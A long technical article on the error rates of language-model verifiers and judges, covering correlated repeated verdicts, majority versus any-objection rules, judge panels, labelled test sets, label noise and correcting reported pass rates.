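A verifier that objects to flawed solutions with probability 0.4 and to sound ones with probability 0.02 accepts 60% of flawed solutions after one reading. If it reads each solution eight times independently and any objection means rejection, false acceptance falls to 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, while false rejection rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%. If 20% of solutions are sound, precision rises from 29% to 93%. The system can stop at the first objection, so it averages about 2.5 readings for a flawed solution and 7.5 for a sound one.

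With the same verifier, a majority vote over seven readings accepts 71% of the bad work, more than a single reading does. Most readings of a flawed solution miss the flaw, so adding readings pushes false acceptance towards 100%. Majority voting reduces errors on solutions that most readings judge correctly and increases them on the others.

### Why real verdicts are correlated

The formula fits the example data poorly. Starting from the error rates of a single verdict, it predicts the following:

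| Rule | False acceptance, if independent | False acceptance, actual | False rejection, if independent | False rejection, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection rejects | 0.1% | 5% | 59.2% | 40% |
| Majority | 10.1% | 20% | 3.4% | 12% |
| Any approval accepts | 76.0% | 55% | 0.01% | 2% |

Repeated verdicts on the same solution tend to agree. If they were independent, about one flawed solution would have received five accept votes, but 40 did. The verifier accepts a randomly chosen flawed solution 24.8% of the time, but if it has already accepted that solution once, it accepts it on a second verdict 51.6% of the time.

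Because of this correlation, the majority rule makes more errors of both kinds than the formula predicts. Under each of the two extreme rules, one kind of error is more common than predicted and the other is less common. Requiring unanimity accepts far more flawed solutions than predicted, but it also rejects many fewer sound ones, because the mistaken objections are concentrated on the same few solutions.

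Some flawed solutions are more convincing than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* models this by giving each solution its own acceptance probability q. Verdicts on the same solution are independent given q, but they are correlated overall because q differs between solutions. As the number of verdicts grows, the share that accept approaches q, so a majority rule eventually accepts every solution with q above one half. If the verifier accepts a solution with a false lemma in 80% of runs, a thousand runs will estimate that rate precisely, but the majority vote will almost certainly still accept the solution.

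Repeated runs may not even vary much. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had models judge code with their sampling randomness set to zero. Among 15 sampled cases from close panel votes, five repeated calls to the same judge produced a differing verdict in only three. Votes like these are mostly copies of the first one, and even with more randomness a vote share can't reveal more than the verifier's q values. (Averaging P(Yes) over the runs instead of counting verdicts gives a finer estimate of the same q.)

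### How many votes a panel is worth

The obvious remedy is to ask different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps, with nine judges from seven model families. The measure is the effective number of votes, borrowed from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. The measured r was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges alone supplied 1.96. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so adding judges with the same correlation would not raise the total above about 2.6.

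The five verdicts in the example data are worth about two independent votes by the same formula, because the correlation between two verdicts is 0.36 on incorrect solutions and 0.33 on correct ones.

Kohli's nine judges, all frontier models, decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items; independent votes would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the right answers.

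The best single judge scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel. On two related data sets it beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. These comparisons somewhat favour the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires labelled data. Sentence pairs on which people disagree are also a poor substitute for proofs or programs, where a flaw is either present or absent.

Shu's data are closer to solution checking and give much the same result. Seven judges read 3,241 programs without running them, and a full test suite determined which programs were correct. The panel had 2.61 effective votes. Its majority was right on 82.44% of programs, while the best judge was right on 87.16%. Several strict judges rejected a lot of correct code, and majority voting gave them the same weight as the best judge. A panel that gives strong and weak judges equal votes will probably do worse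 than its best member, but I would not conclude from this that all panels do.

### When one more vote can change the outcome

Shu also shows when replacing one vote with evidence from an additional source can change a panel's decision. The replacement changes the total by at most one, so in a seven-judge panel it can flip the decision only when the vote was 4–3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. For a general threshold k, one replaced vote can affect only solutions with k or k − 1 accept votes. Under the majority rule in the example data, these are the 192 of the 1,000 solutions with two or three accept votes.

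Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of each program's tests. Replacing a randomly chosen judge's vote raised accuracy on the 4–3 cases by 11.2 percentage points and left it unchanged on all others, so overall accuracy rose from 82.44% to 84.26%. Replacing a vote on the majority side, which lets the tests overturn a 4–3 decision, raised overall accuracy to 85.62%. The effective number of votes did not measurably change (it was 2.57 after the replacement), so an improvement confined to close cases can leave that statistic almost unchanged.

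One of these close cases was a program that counts the n-digit numbers starting or ending with 1. It handles n = 1 separately and otherwise returns 18 × 10ⁿ⁻², which is correct. Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them because of its own mistaken derivation. The program passed the tests, and the extra vote reversed the decision.

A system that already has several verdicts can save money by calling an expensive check only when one more vote could change the result. This can't correct every error, because 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on programs where the margin was too wide for a single vote to matter. In Shu's setup, the partial tests alone did better than any panel policy, at 87.60%. They had an advantage because they were a subset of the suite that defined correctness, so they could never reject a program that passed the full suite.

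### When majority voting lowers precision

Whether repeated verdicts with a majority rule are worth having comes down to a condition in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Let F₁ be the share of wrong answers that one verdict accepts and Fₖ the share that a majority of k verdicts accepts, with T₁ and Tₖ the same shares for correct answers. Precision for one verdict is

p × T₁ / (p × T₁ + (1 − p) × F₁)

and depends, for a fixed base rate p, only on the ratio F₁/T₁. Majority voting therefore lowers precision exactly when

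Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptance alone is not enough. In the example data, the majority of five multiplies false acceptances by 0.81 and true acceptances by 1.05, so precision rises from 45.7% to 52.4%.

With the same wrong answers, majority voting can lower or raise precision, depending on how consistently the verifier judges each correct answer. Suppose that 40% of the answers are correct, and that 60% of the wrong answers each have a 75% chance of acceptance per verdict, while the rest have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and the majority of a very large number of verdicts accepts 60%. If the verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the others, voting accepts no more correct answers than a single verdict does, and precision falls from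 56.1% to 50.0%. If instead every correct answer has a 60% chance of acceptance per verdict, voting eventually accepts them all, and precision rises from 46.0% to 52.6% despite the extra false acceptances.

The study tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight judges. Each call drew one judge at random, so the repeated verdicts came from a pool of models rather than a single model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and for right answers from 0.931 to 0.955. The rate for wrong answers rose by a larger proportion, so the condition holds and pooled precision falls. The fall is slight, from 64.7% to 64.1% if there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Nine calls lowered the attainable precision on 61% of problems but left its average across problems unchanged.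 The extra calls neither helped nor hurt much on this benchmark, changing the share of problems that ended with a correct submitted answer by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to these problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which is why repeating the call didn't help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fewer wrong answers were accepted by that many judges. Making nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and by 1.07 for right ones. When the system submitted a random accepted answer, the extra calls raised its success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers per question, 3.3 with 16, and 4.8 with 64. The gain is smaller with few candidates because the system then often fails for lack of any acceptable answer, which better precision can't fix.

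These gains don't account for the compute the calls use. When a judge call is counted as using as much compute as generating one more answer, always using nine calls loses 3.84 points on GPQA compared with the best use of the same compute budget, and always using one call loses 2.58. On MATH-500, the losses are 1.69 points with nine calls and 0.10 with one.

Using average error rates to predict the gain is also risky. On GPQA, a forecast that applied the same acceptance rates to every question gave gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the real gain at every sample size. The judges' acceptance rates vary with question difficulty, which an average does not capture. It is safer to collect several verdicts on each of a few hundred labelled solutions and compute Fₖ/F₁ and Tₖ/T₁ directly. The same comparison works for any other voting rule.

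### Rejecting on any objection

The any-objection rule seems well suited to proof checking, because proof verifiers mostly fail by missing errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to recent competition problems, reports that weaker verifiers mark nearly everything as correct. Judging whole solutions in a single pass, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct solutions and 80% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5 accepted 86% of the correct solutions and 6% of the flawed ones.

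Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, built three methods on the rule:

- **Simple:** the verifier reads the whole proof n times, and one objection rejects it.
- **Vertical:** a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines. The verifier sees the whole proof each time but checks only one chunk for errors.
- **Progressive:** the verifier first reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on for up to n rounds. A proof drops out as soon as a round finds an error, so obvious errors cost one reading and only the surviving proofs get the close inspection. With three rounds, the maximum is seven readings.

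Huang and colleagues first tried majority voting, but its results barely changed as the number of readings grew, while the results of rejecting on any objection kept improving. Their explanation is that any one reading is unlikely to find a subtle error, so the readings that do find it are outvoted. Objections are more informative than approvals, because a model that objects usually points to something, whereas a model that approves may have missed an error.

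Majority voting changed almost nothing, which suggests that errors are correlated across readings of the same proof. GPT-5-mini caught about 67.5% of flawed proofs in a single reading (calculated from its reported balanced F1, which combines the two error rates). If every flawed proof had that same chance of detection, a majority of 11 readings would catch 89%. The flat result fits a mixture of some flawed proofs that nearly all readings catch and others that nearly all miss.

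The main test used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems with grades from human experts. Only full marks counted as correct. GPT-5-mini's error rates were:

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | about 34% | 8.3% |
| Progressive, three rounds | 18.4% | 15.0% |

The method nearly halved false acceptances and nearly doubled false rejections, though some of those rejections were justified because the expert labels had missed real errors. This is a much better trade than a single reading allows. Rejecting accepted proofs at random until false rejection reached 15% would leave false acceptance at about 31%.

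On a subset of 300 solutions, rejecting a proof if any of twelve full readings objected gave a balanced F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for one reading. That score means that at most 23% of the correct proofs were rejected. If the readings had been independent, each with the 7.7% false rejection rate of a single reading, 62% of the correct proofs would have drawn at least one objection. The rule is usable here because the readings are correlated, with false objections repeatedly falling on the same proofs.

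Progressive checking scored 0.85 on the same subset, used a fifth of the tokens, and cost 1.4 cents per proof instead of 7.1. Huang and colleagues also tested the methods in a loop in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, checked and revised its own solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 out of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve full readings per check, and 22 with progressive checking, which again used fewer tokens. Six problems are too few to put much weight on the difference between 17 and 22.

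The any-objection rule depends on the quality of the objections. If a model raises spurious ones at random, each extra reading leads the rule to reject more valid solutions. Nie and colleagues tested the rule with 16 readings on three sets of mathematical solutions, using two models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini. In four of the six combinations, it rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions in every trial, and in a fifth combination it often did. Only with GPT-5-mini on the Hard2Verify solutions did it reject no more than 5% of the valid solutions. In that case it did as well as the best threshold on the vote share, rejecting 82.9% of the flawed solutions.

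This finding is compatible with the results on IMO-GradingBench because the two studies use different criteria. A large enough drop in false acceptance raises balanced F1 even if false rejection doubles. Nie and colleagues want few rejections of valid work, and by that standard the 15.0% in the table above would also be too high.

### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

The five rules in the example data are points on one tradeoff curve, and changing k, the number of accepting verdicts required, only moves along that curve. Using five verdicts instead of one improved the curve by averaging out random variation between readings. Adding more verdicts eventually yields almost no further improvement, because each solution's share of accepting verdicts approaches q, the probability that a single verdict accepts it.

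Nie and colleagues measured when additional judgments stop helping. They took up to 64 judgments of each solution by gpt-oss-120b and, for each number of judgments, chose the threshold that rejected the most flawed solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. When the number of judgments rose from 16 to 64, the share of flawed solutions rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on a set of Putnam competition problems and stayed at 35.6% on a set of research problems.

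To get a better curve they changed the question. Their method, OSVerify, assumes that it is easier to check a specific alleged error than to decide whether a long solution contains one. It works in two stages:

1. **Proposing errors.** A model splits the solution into two parts and splits those again. It then examines the whole solution and each part in turn, always with the full text in view, and lists every error it suspects. This stage should miss as little as possible, and false alarms do little harm.
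2. **Validating errors.** A second prompt takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The validator does this 16 times per error. The error's score is the share of "substantial" votes.

The solution's rejection score is the highest score among its suspected errors, because one fatal error invalidates a proof. If this score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution. As under the any-objection rule, one objection is enough for rejection, but it only counts once repeated checks have confirmed it. Voting also helps more on individual suspected errors than on whole solutions. On the research problems, going from 10 to 30 validation votes raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%, under the requirement that no valid solution be rejected.

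The main evidence for the assumption is that discrimination on the research problems was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors. The 0.68 is the chance that a flawed solution gets a higher rejection score than a valid one. The 0.90 is the chance that a substantial error gets a higher score than a minor or imaginary one. The two figures cover different items with different labels, since humans graded the solutions and a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the suspected errors. The comparison supports the idea that specific errors are easier to judge, but it doesn't show that discrimination between whole solutions improved by that much.

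The better evidence is what happens to whole solutions. With gpt-oss-120b in every role, and no more than 5% of valid solutions rejected, the methods accepted these shares of the flawed ones:

| Solutions (valid / flawed) | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems (50 / 58) | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (37 / 163) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
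| Research problems (35 / 59) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

OSVerify cuts the number of flawed solutions left for experts to read by 46% on average over the three sets. Training the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 suspected errors, each labeled as fatal or not, raises this to 57%. Most of the extra gain comes from the Putnam problems, which resemble much of the training data. On Hard2Verify, the trained validator did slightly worse.

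At roughly 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the flawed solutions, OSVerify rejected 86.2%, and the trained version rejected 94.8%, so more computation doesn't explain the difference.

The sets are small, though. A 5% limit allows two rejections among 50 valid solutions and only one among 35 or 37, so a single unlucky solution can move the threshold a lot. The table's thresholds were also chosen on the same solutions used to score the method. In a separate check, Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming for 5% false rejection. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting on whole solutions rejected nothing, because too many of the 100 valid solutions for that target had drawn an objection in all 16 judgments.

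*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* reports a less clear result for a similar idea. Its method lists the claims a proof has to establish, rejects the proof on the first confirmed failure, and checks that each objection is faithful to what the proof says. This raised accuracy from 84% to 92% on the first 50 solutions of its IMO-GradingBench sample, but on 300 solutions the progressive method was still the most accurate, at 90%. Validating objections can also dismiss a real error, so whether it helps depends on how many of the original objections were spurious.

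Whether a rejection is correct also depends on which errors justify rejecting a paper. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 held up after revision. A verifier is therefore right to reject these papers if its task is to check the proofs as written, but wrong if its task is to determine whether the theorems are true. Its instructions have to specify which task it is doing before anyone counts its errors.

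## Measuring the two error rates on labelled solutions

Calculating the example's error rates requires knowing which 200 of the 1,000 solutions are correct. For a real verifier, someone has to label a sample of solutions as correct or incorrect by reading them, comparing them with an answer key or running tests.

### Building the labelled set

The solutions should come from the generator that the verifier will check in practice, because planted errors can be unrealistically easy to spot. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, altered single figures in large companies' financial statements and asked models whether the statements were consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 altered statements, but some contained telltale decimals, such as 534.66 in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the model caught only 79%, so its false acceptance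 rate rose from 0% to 21%.

The labelled set needs enough correct and incorrect solutions to estimate both error rates. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 correct solutions if the base rate is 20%, but only about 20 if it is 2%. Each error rate is calculated within one class, so the set may contain a larger share of correct solutions than the generator produces. Labelling only the solutions the verifier accepts is not a valid way to find correct ones, because it leaves out every false rejection. A valid method that needs fewer labels than labelling everything is to label all the accepted solutions and a random tenth of the rejected ones, then count each labelled rejection ten times.

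The mix of easy and hard problems should roughly match the mix expected in use, since difficulty affects false rejections. The correct solutions should also differ from each other. Of the 1,566 valid cases that Yin and colleagues used, 1,344 were variants of a reference solution that changed the formatting or did the task in another way. They required each task's cases to expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.

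The incorrect solutions should include a few empty or meaningless responses. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. It also helps to decide in advance how to count calls that time out or return no readable verdict. If the finished system will submit only accepted solutions, these calls should count as rejections.

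One part of the labelled set should be used to choose the threshold and another to measure the error rates at that threshold. Using the same solutions for both makes the verifier look better than it is. Suppose there are 50 incorrect solutions and the threshold is just above their highest score. The observed false acceptance rate is then zero however poor the verifier is, but a new incorrect solution still has, on average, a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all 50.

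All attempts at one problem belong in the same part. Otherwise a threshold or prompt that happens to suit the problems in the first part will also do well in the second, and the test won't measure how well that threshold or prompt works on new problems. If the example's 1,000 solutions were ten attempts at each of 100 problems, each part could have 50 problems, with about 100 correct and 400 incorrect solutions.

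### Sampling error

For an error rate e observed on n solutions, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

e ± 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

When the example verifier requires all five votes, it accepts 40 of 800 incorrect solutions, a false acceptance rate of 5% plus or minus about 1.5 points. It rejects 80 of 200 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 40% plus or minus about 7 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many labelled solutions, and if only half of the current solutions are available for testing, the margins grow to 2.1 and 9.6 points.

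The formula fails when the verifier makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. A verifier with a true false acceptance rate of 6% would still have a 4.5% chance of accepting none of 50 incorrect solutions, so that result is compatible with a rate near 6%. The upper limit after n solutions without an error is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 solutions with no errors. The Wilson interval, which also works near 0% and 100%, gives a slightly higher limit because it is two-sided. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected none of Panda's 43 unaltered statements, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 8.2% for its false rejection rate.

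Experts have to label research-level proofs, so test sets are often tiny. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a verifier that rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 0% to 28% for false acceptance and from 10% to 57% for false rejection.

These intervals assume that the solutions are independent. But a generator often repeats a mistake when it attempts the same problem again, and a verifier that misses the mistake once will probably miss it again. By the formula for a panel's effective votes, m attempts at one problem count as m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent solutions, where r is now the correlation between the verifier's errors on two attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for rule-based answer checkers, measured across eight attempts. Some of this correlation may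 reflect how hard each problem is, but it widens the interval whatever its cause.

Suppose the 800 incorrect solutions in the example were eight attempts at each of 100 problems, with the same correlation. Each set of eight attempts would then count as 1.7 independent solutions, and all 800 would count as 170. The margin on the 5% false acceptance rate would grow from 1.5 to 3.3 points. Even unlimited attempts at one problem would count as only 1.9 independent solutions, so labelling solutions to new problems is better than labelling more attempts at the same ones.

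A bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula. It draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each drawn problem, and recalculates the error rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### How wrong labels distort the rates

If a share w of the solutions labelled correct are really flawed, and the verifier treats them like other flawed solutions, then

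measured FR = (1 − w) × FR + w × (1 − FA)

With w at 5%, the example verifier's false rejection rate under the majority rule would appear to be 15.4% instead of 12%. Wrong labels distort the measured rate most when the verifier is good: a perfect verifier would appear to have a false rejection rate of 5%, all of it from labelling errors.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they audited rejections made by their progressive method, in which any objection rejects the proof. They read proofs that human experts had given full marks but the method had rejected, and classified the errors that the verifier had reported:

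| Verifier | Cases | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error missed by the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Nearly half of GPT-5's apparent false rejections were correct, and only two were plainly wrong. Another nine pointed to minor errors, and whether those justified rejection depends on how strict the verifier should be. The same labels were good enough to measure Qwen3-30B-A3B's false rejections, since 18 of its 20 objections were unfounded.

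GPT-5-mini's measured false rejection rate with this method was 15.0%. If half of those rejections were correct, the true rate is about 8%. Only 20 cases were audited, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 11%.

The audit covered only rejections, so it could only make the verifiers look better. Both the annotators and the verifier probably accepted some flawed proofs, and these false acceptances are still counted as correct verdicts. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of cases where the verdict and the label agree.

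Sometimes the verifier and the annotator apply different conventions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, one proof divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. The definition allows those entries to be zero, so the verifier rejected the proof. The human expert accepted it because the entries are positive in typical uses. The study counts this as a false rejection, but the rejection would be correct under a literal reading of the problem.

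Automatic labels have larger errors. Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one in an unexpected format. According to Gupta and Joshi, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such checkers recognised, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. They also report that *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The most common causes of these false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

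If 38.5% of the solutions labelled incorrect were correct, a perfect verifier would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 38.5%. The example verifier's rate under the majority rule would appear to be 46% instead of 20%. It is therefore worth reading some of the "incorrect" solutions a verifier accepted before concluding that it accepts too much.

A second model can recheck the answers that the rules rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate how often a rule-based checker is wrong. When the second model is used for labelling, it should not be the verifier under test, because the verifier would then be measured against its own labels. The second model's labels also need human spot checks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted only 59% of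 the correct answers that the rules had not passed, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Answer matching has the opposite problem when the task is to check reasoning, because it labels as correct any solution that reaches the right answer, even by a flawed argument. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions across different models, data sets and sampling methods. If a verifier correctly rejects one, answer matching counts that as a false rejection.

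When solutions are labelled by running code, faulty tests can produce wrong labels. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their 267 initial tasks because of faulty checks. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

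### How untuned verifiers err

Most untuned verifiers, meaning those whose threshold and prompt nobody has adjusted using labelled data, lean towards accepting. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite from Cai and colleagues had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% on MATH-500 and a false rejection rate of 16.2%. A rule-based checker in Cai and colleagues' study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

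Gupta and Joshi's main counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) with a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured these rates in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, using 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers to grade-school problems from GSM8K. They made the incorrect answers by changing numbers in correct ones, so the 2.0% may not hold for mistakes that a generator makes by itself. They also used a threshold to turn the model's continuous scores into verdicts. A lower threshold would have accepted more answers of both kinds, so the threshold partly explains why false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

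In FINVERBENCH, nine of the 14 complete runs rejected 95% to 100% of the 43 unaltered statements, and seven of those nine rejected every statement, altered or not. The table shows some of the runs alongside the other verifiers. Its last column gives Youden's index J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

| Verifier | Material | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
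|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model tested by Cai and colleagues | Competition problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school problems | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Grade-school problems | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming problems | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Financial statements | 50.0% | 20.9% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Financial statements | 6.5% | 74.4% | 0.19 |
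| GPT-4.1 | Financial statements | 0% | 95.3% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Financial statements | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The first two verifiers have similar values of J, but one leans towards accepting solutions and the other towards rejecting them. A model's lean isn't fixed, since GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards rejecting here but accepted 80% of the flawed solutions to competition problems in *Hard2Verify*.

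Panda's prompt partly explains the extreme result. It listed relationships for the model to check, such as whether the items in a section add up to the stated total, but the simplified statements left out some items. GPT-4.1 correctly added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then rejected the statement because it gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The difference was assets that the statement didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false rejections, 39 were for real but harmless differences like this.

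No threshold can help a verifier that gives a bare "reject" to everything, so the first thing to change is the prompt. That may not be enough, since MiniMax M2.5, one of the seven models that rejected everything, did the same with two other prompts.

Even with a stronger model, both error rates need to be measured. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in Yin and colleagues' main comparison, wrote checking programs that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones.

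### Correcting a reported pass rate

Evaluations often report the share of a model's answers that a verifier accepts as if it were the share that are correct. In the example, the majority rule accepts 33.6% of solutions, although only 20% are correct. The accepted share A consists of the correct solutions that the verifier accepts and the incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts:

A = p × (1 − FR) + (1 − p) × FA

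Solving for the base rate p gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978:

p = (A − FA) / (1 − FA − FR)

For the example, this is (0.336 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.12) = 0.136 / 0.68, or 20%. If acceptance requires all five votes, the accepted share is 16%, and the formula gives (0.16 − 0.05) / 0.55, also 20%. The example uses one data set throughout, but in practice the formula is useful for a large unlabelled batch, with error rates measured on a smaller labelled set.

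Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected share of accepted solutions is higher than the base rate when the base rate is below FA / (FA + FR), and lower when it is above. In the example, the accepted share equals the base rate at 62.5%. If 90% of the solutions were correct, the same verifier would accept only 81.2% of all solutions.

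The corrected figure is less certain than the uncorrected one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues use an interval that includes both sources of error. Leaving out a small adjustment for sample size, its margin is

1.96 × √( A(1 − A)/n + (1 − p)² × FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + p² × FR(1 − FR)/m₁ ) / (1 − FA − FR)

where n is the number of unlabelled solutions, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions in the labelled set. Suppose the verifier accepts 33.6% of 1,000 new solutions, and its error rates come from the example's 800 incorrect and 200 correct ones. The corrected estimate is 20% plus or minus 5.6 points. With only 100 labelled solutions of each class, the margin would be 10.3 points.

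The formula also shows which class needs more labels. When most solutions are incorrect, uncertainty about the false acceptance rate matters most. With the example's rates, the interval is shortest when about five incorrect solutions are labelled for every correct one. Lee and colleagues propose first labelling about ten solutions of each class, then using the rough error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

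The correction divides by J (1 − FA − FR), so it magnifies errors when the verifier is poor. At a J of 0.2, a 2-point error in the accepted share becomes a 10-point error in the corrected share. The corrected share can also be negative if the accepted share is below the measured false acceptance rate.

### Reusing one set of error rates for several models

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the base rate changes, as long as the verifier's error rates depend only on whether a solution is correct. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that measuring the rates once and using them to correct the pass rates of many generators can reverse the ranking of two models.

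Suppose the example verifier also checks a second generator, whose mistakes are more convincing. The verifier's false acceptance rate on these mistakes is 35% instead of 20%, while its false rejection rate stays at 12%. If 15% of the second generator's solutions are correct, the verifier accepts 0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × 0.35, or about 43%. Correcting this acceptance rate with the error rates measured on the first generator gives an estimate that 33.8% of the solutions are correct. The second generator then appears far better than the first, which is right 20% of the time, although the second is worse.

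Fiedler measured J separately for two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, and the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. Using the same error rates for both models there ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In mathematics, the differences were smaller and the corrected estimates did relatively well. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, estimates corrected with shared error rates were further from the truth, on average, than uncorrected ones.

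One alternative, PPI++, takes the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of the model's own output and adjusts it according to how much the verifier's acceptance rate differs between that sample and the unlabelled batch. In Fiedler's simulations it was much more stable when J was low. But Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased when the labelled sample and the batch differ, for example in difficulty, while the Rogan-Gladen formula stays unbiased if the verifier's error rates don't change. The choice depends on whether it is safer to assume that the labelled sample resembles the batch or that the error rates are the same on both.

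Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both. This requires some labels for every model, so sharing saves less labelling. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.02, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with one large enough to make a close comparison unreliable.

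## Reading ROC and precision-recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a verifier's operating points at once. Its horizontal axis is the false acceptance rate, and its vertical axis is the share of correct solutions accepted, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate. To draw the curve for the example data, start with a threshold so high that the verifier accepts nothing, then lower it one vote at a time:

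| Accept votes needed | Incorrect solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Slope of the segment ending here |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 0% | 0% | |
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| 4 | 12% | 78% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 20% | 88% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 32% | 94% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 55% | 98% | 0.17 |
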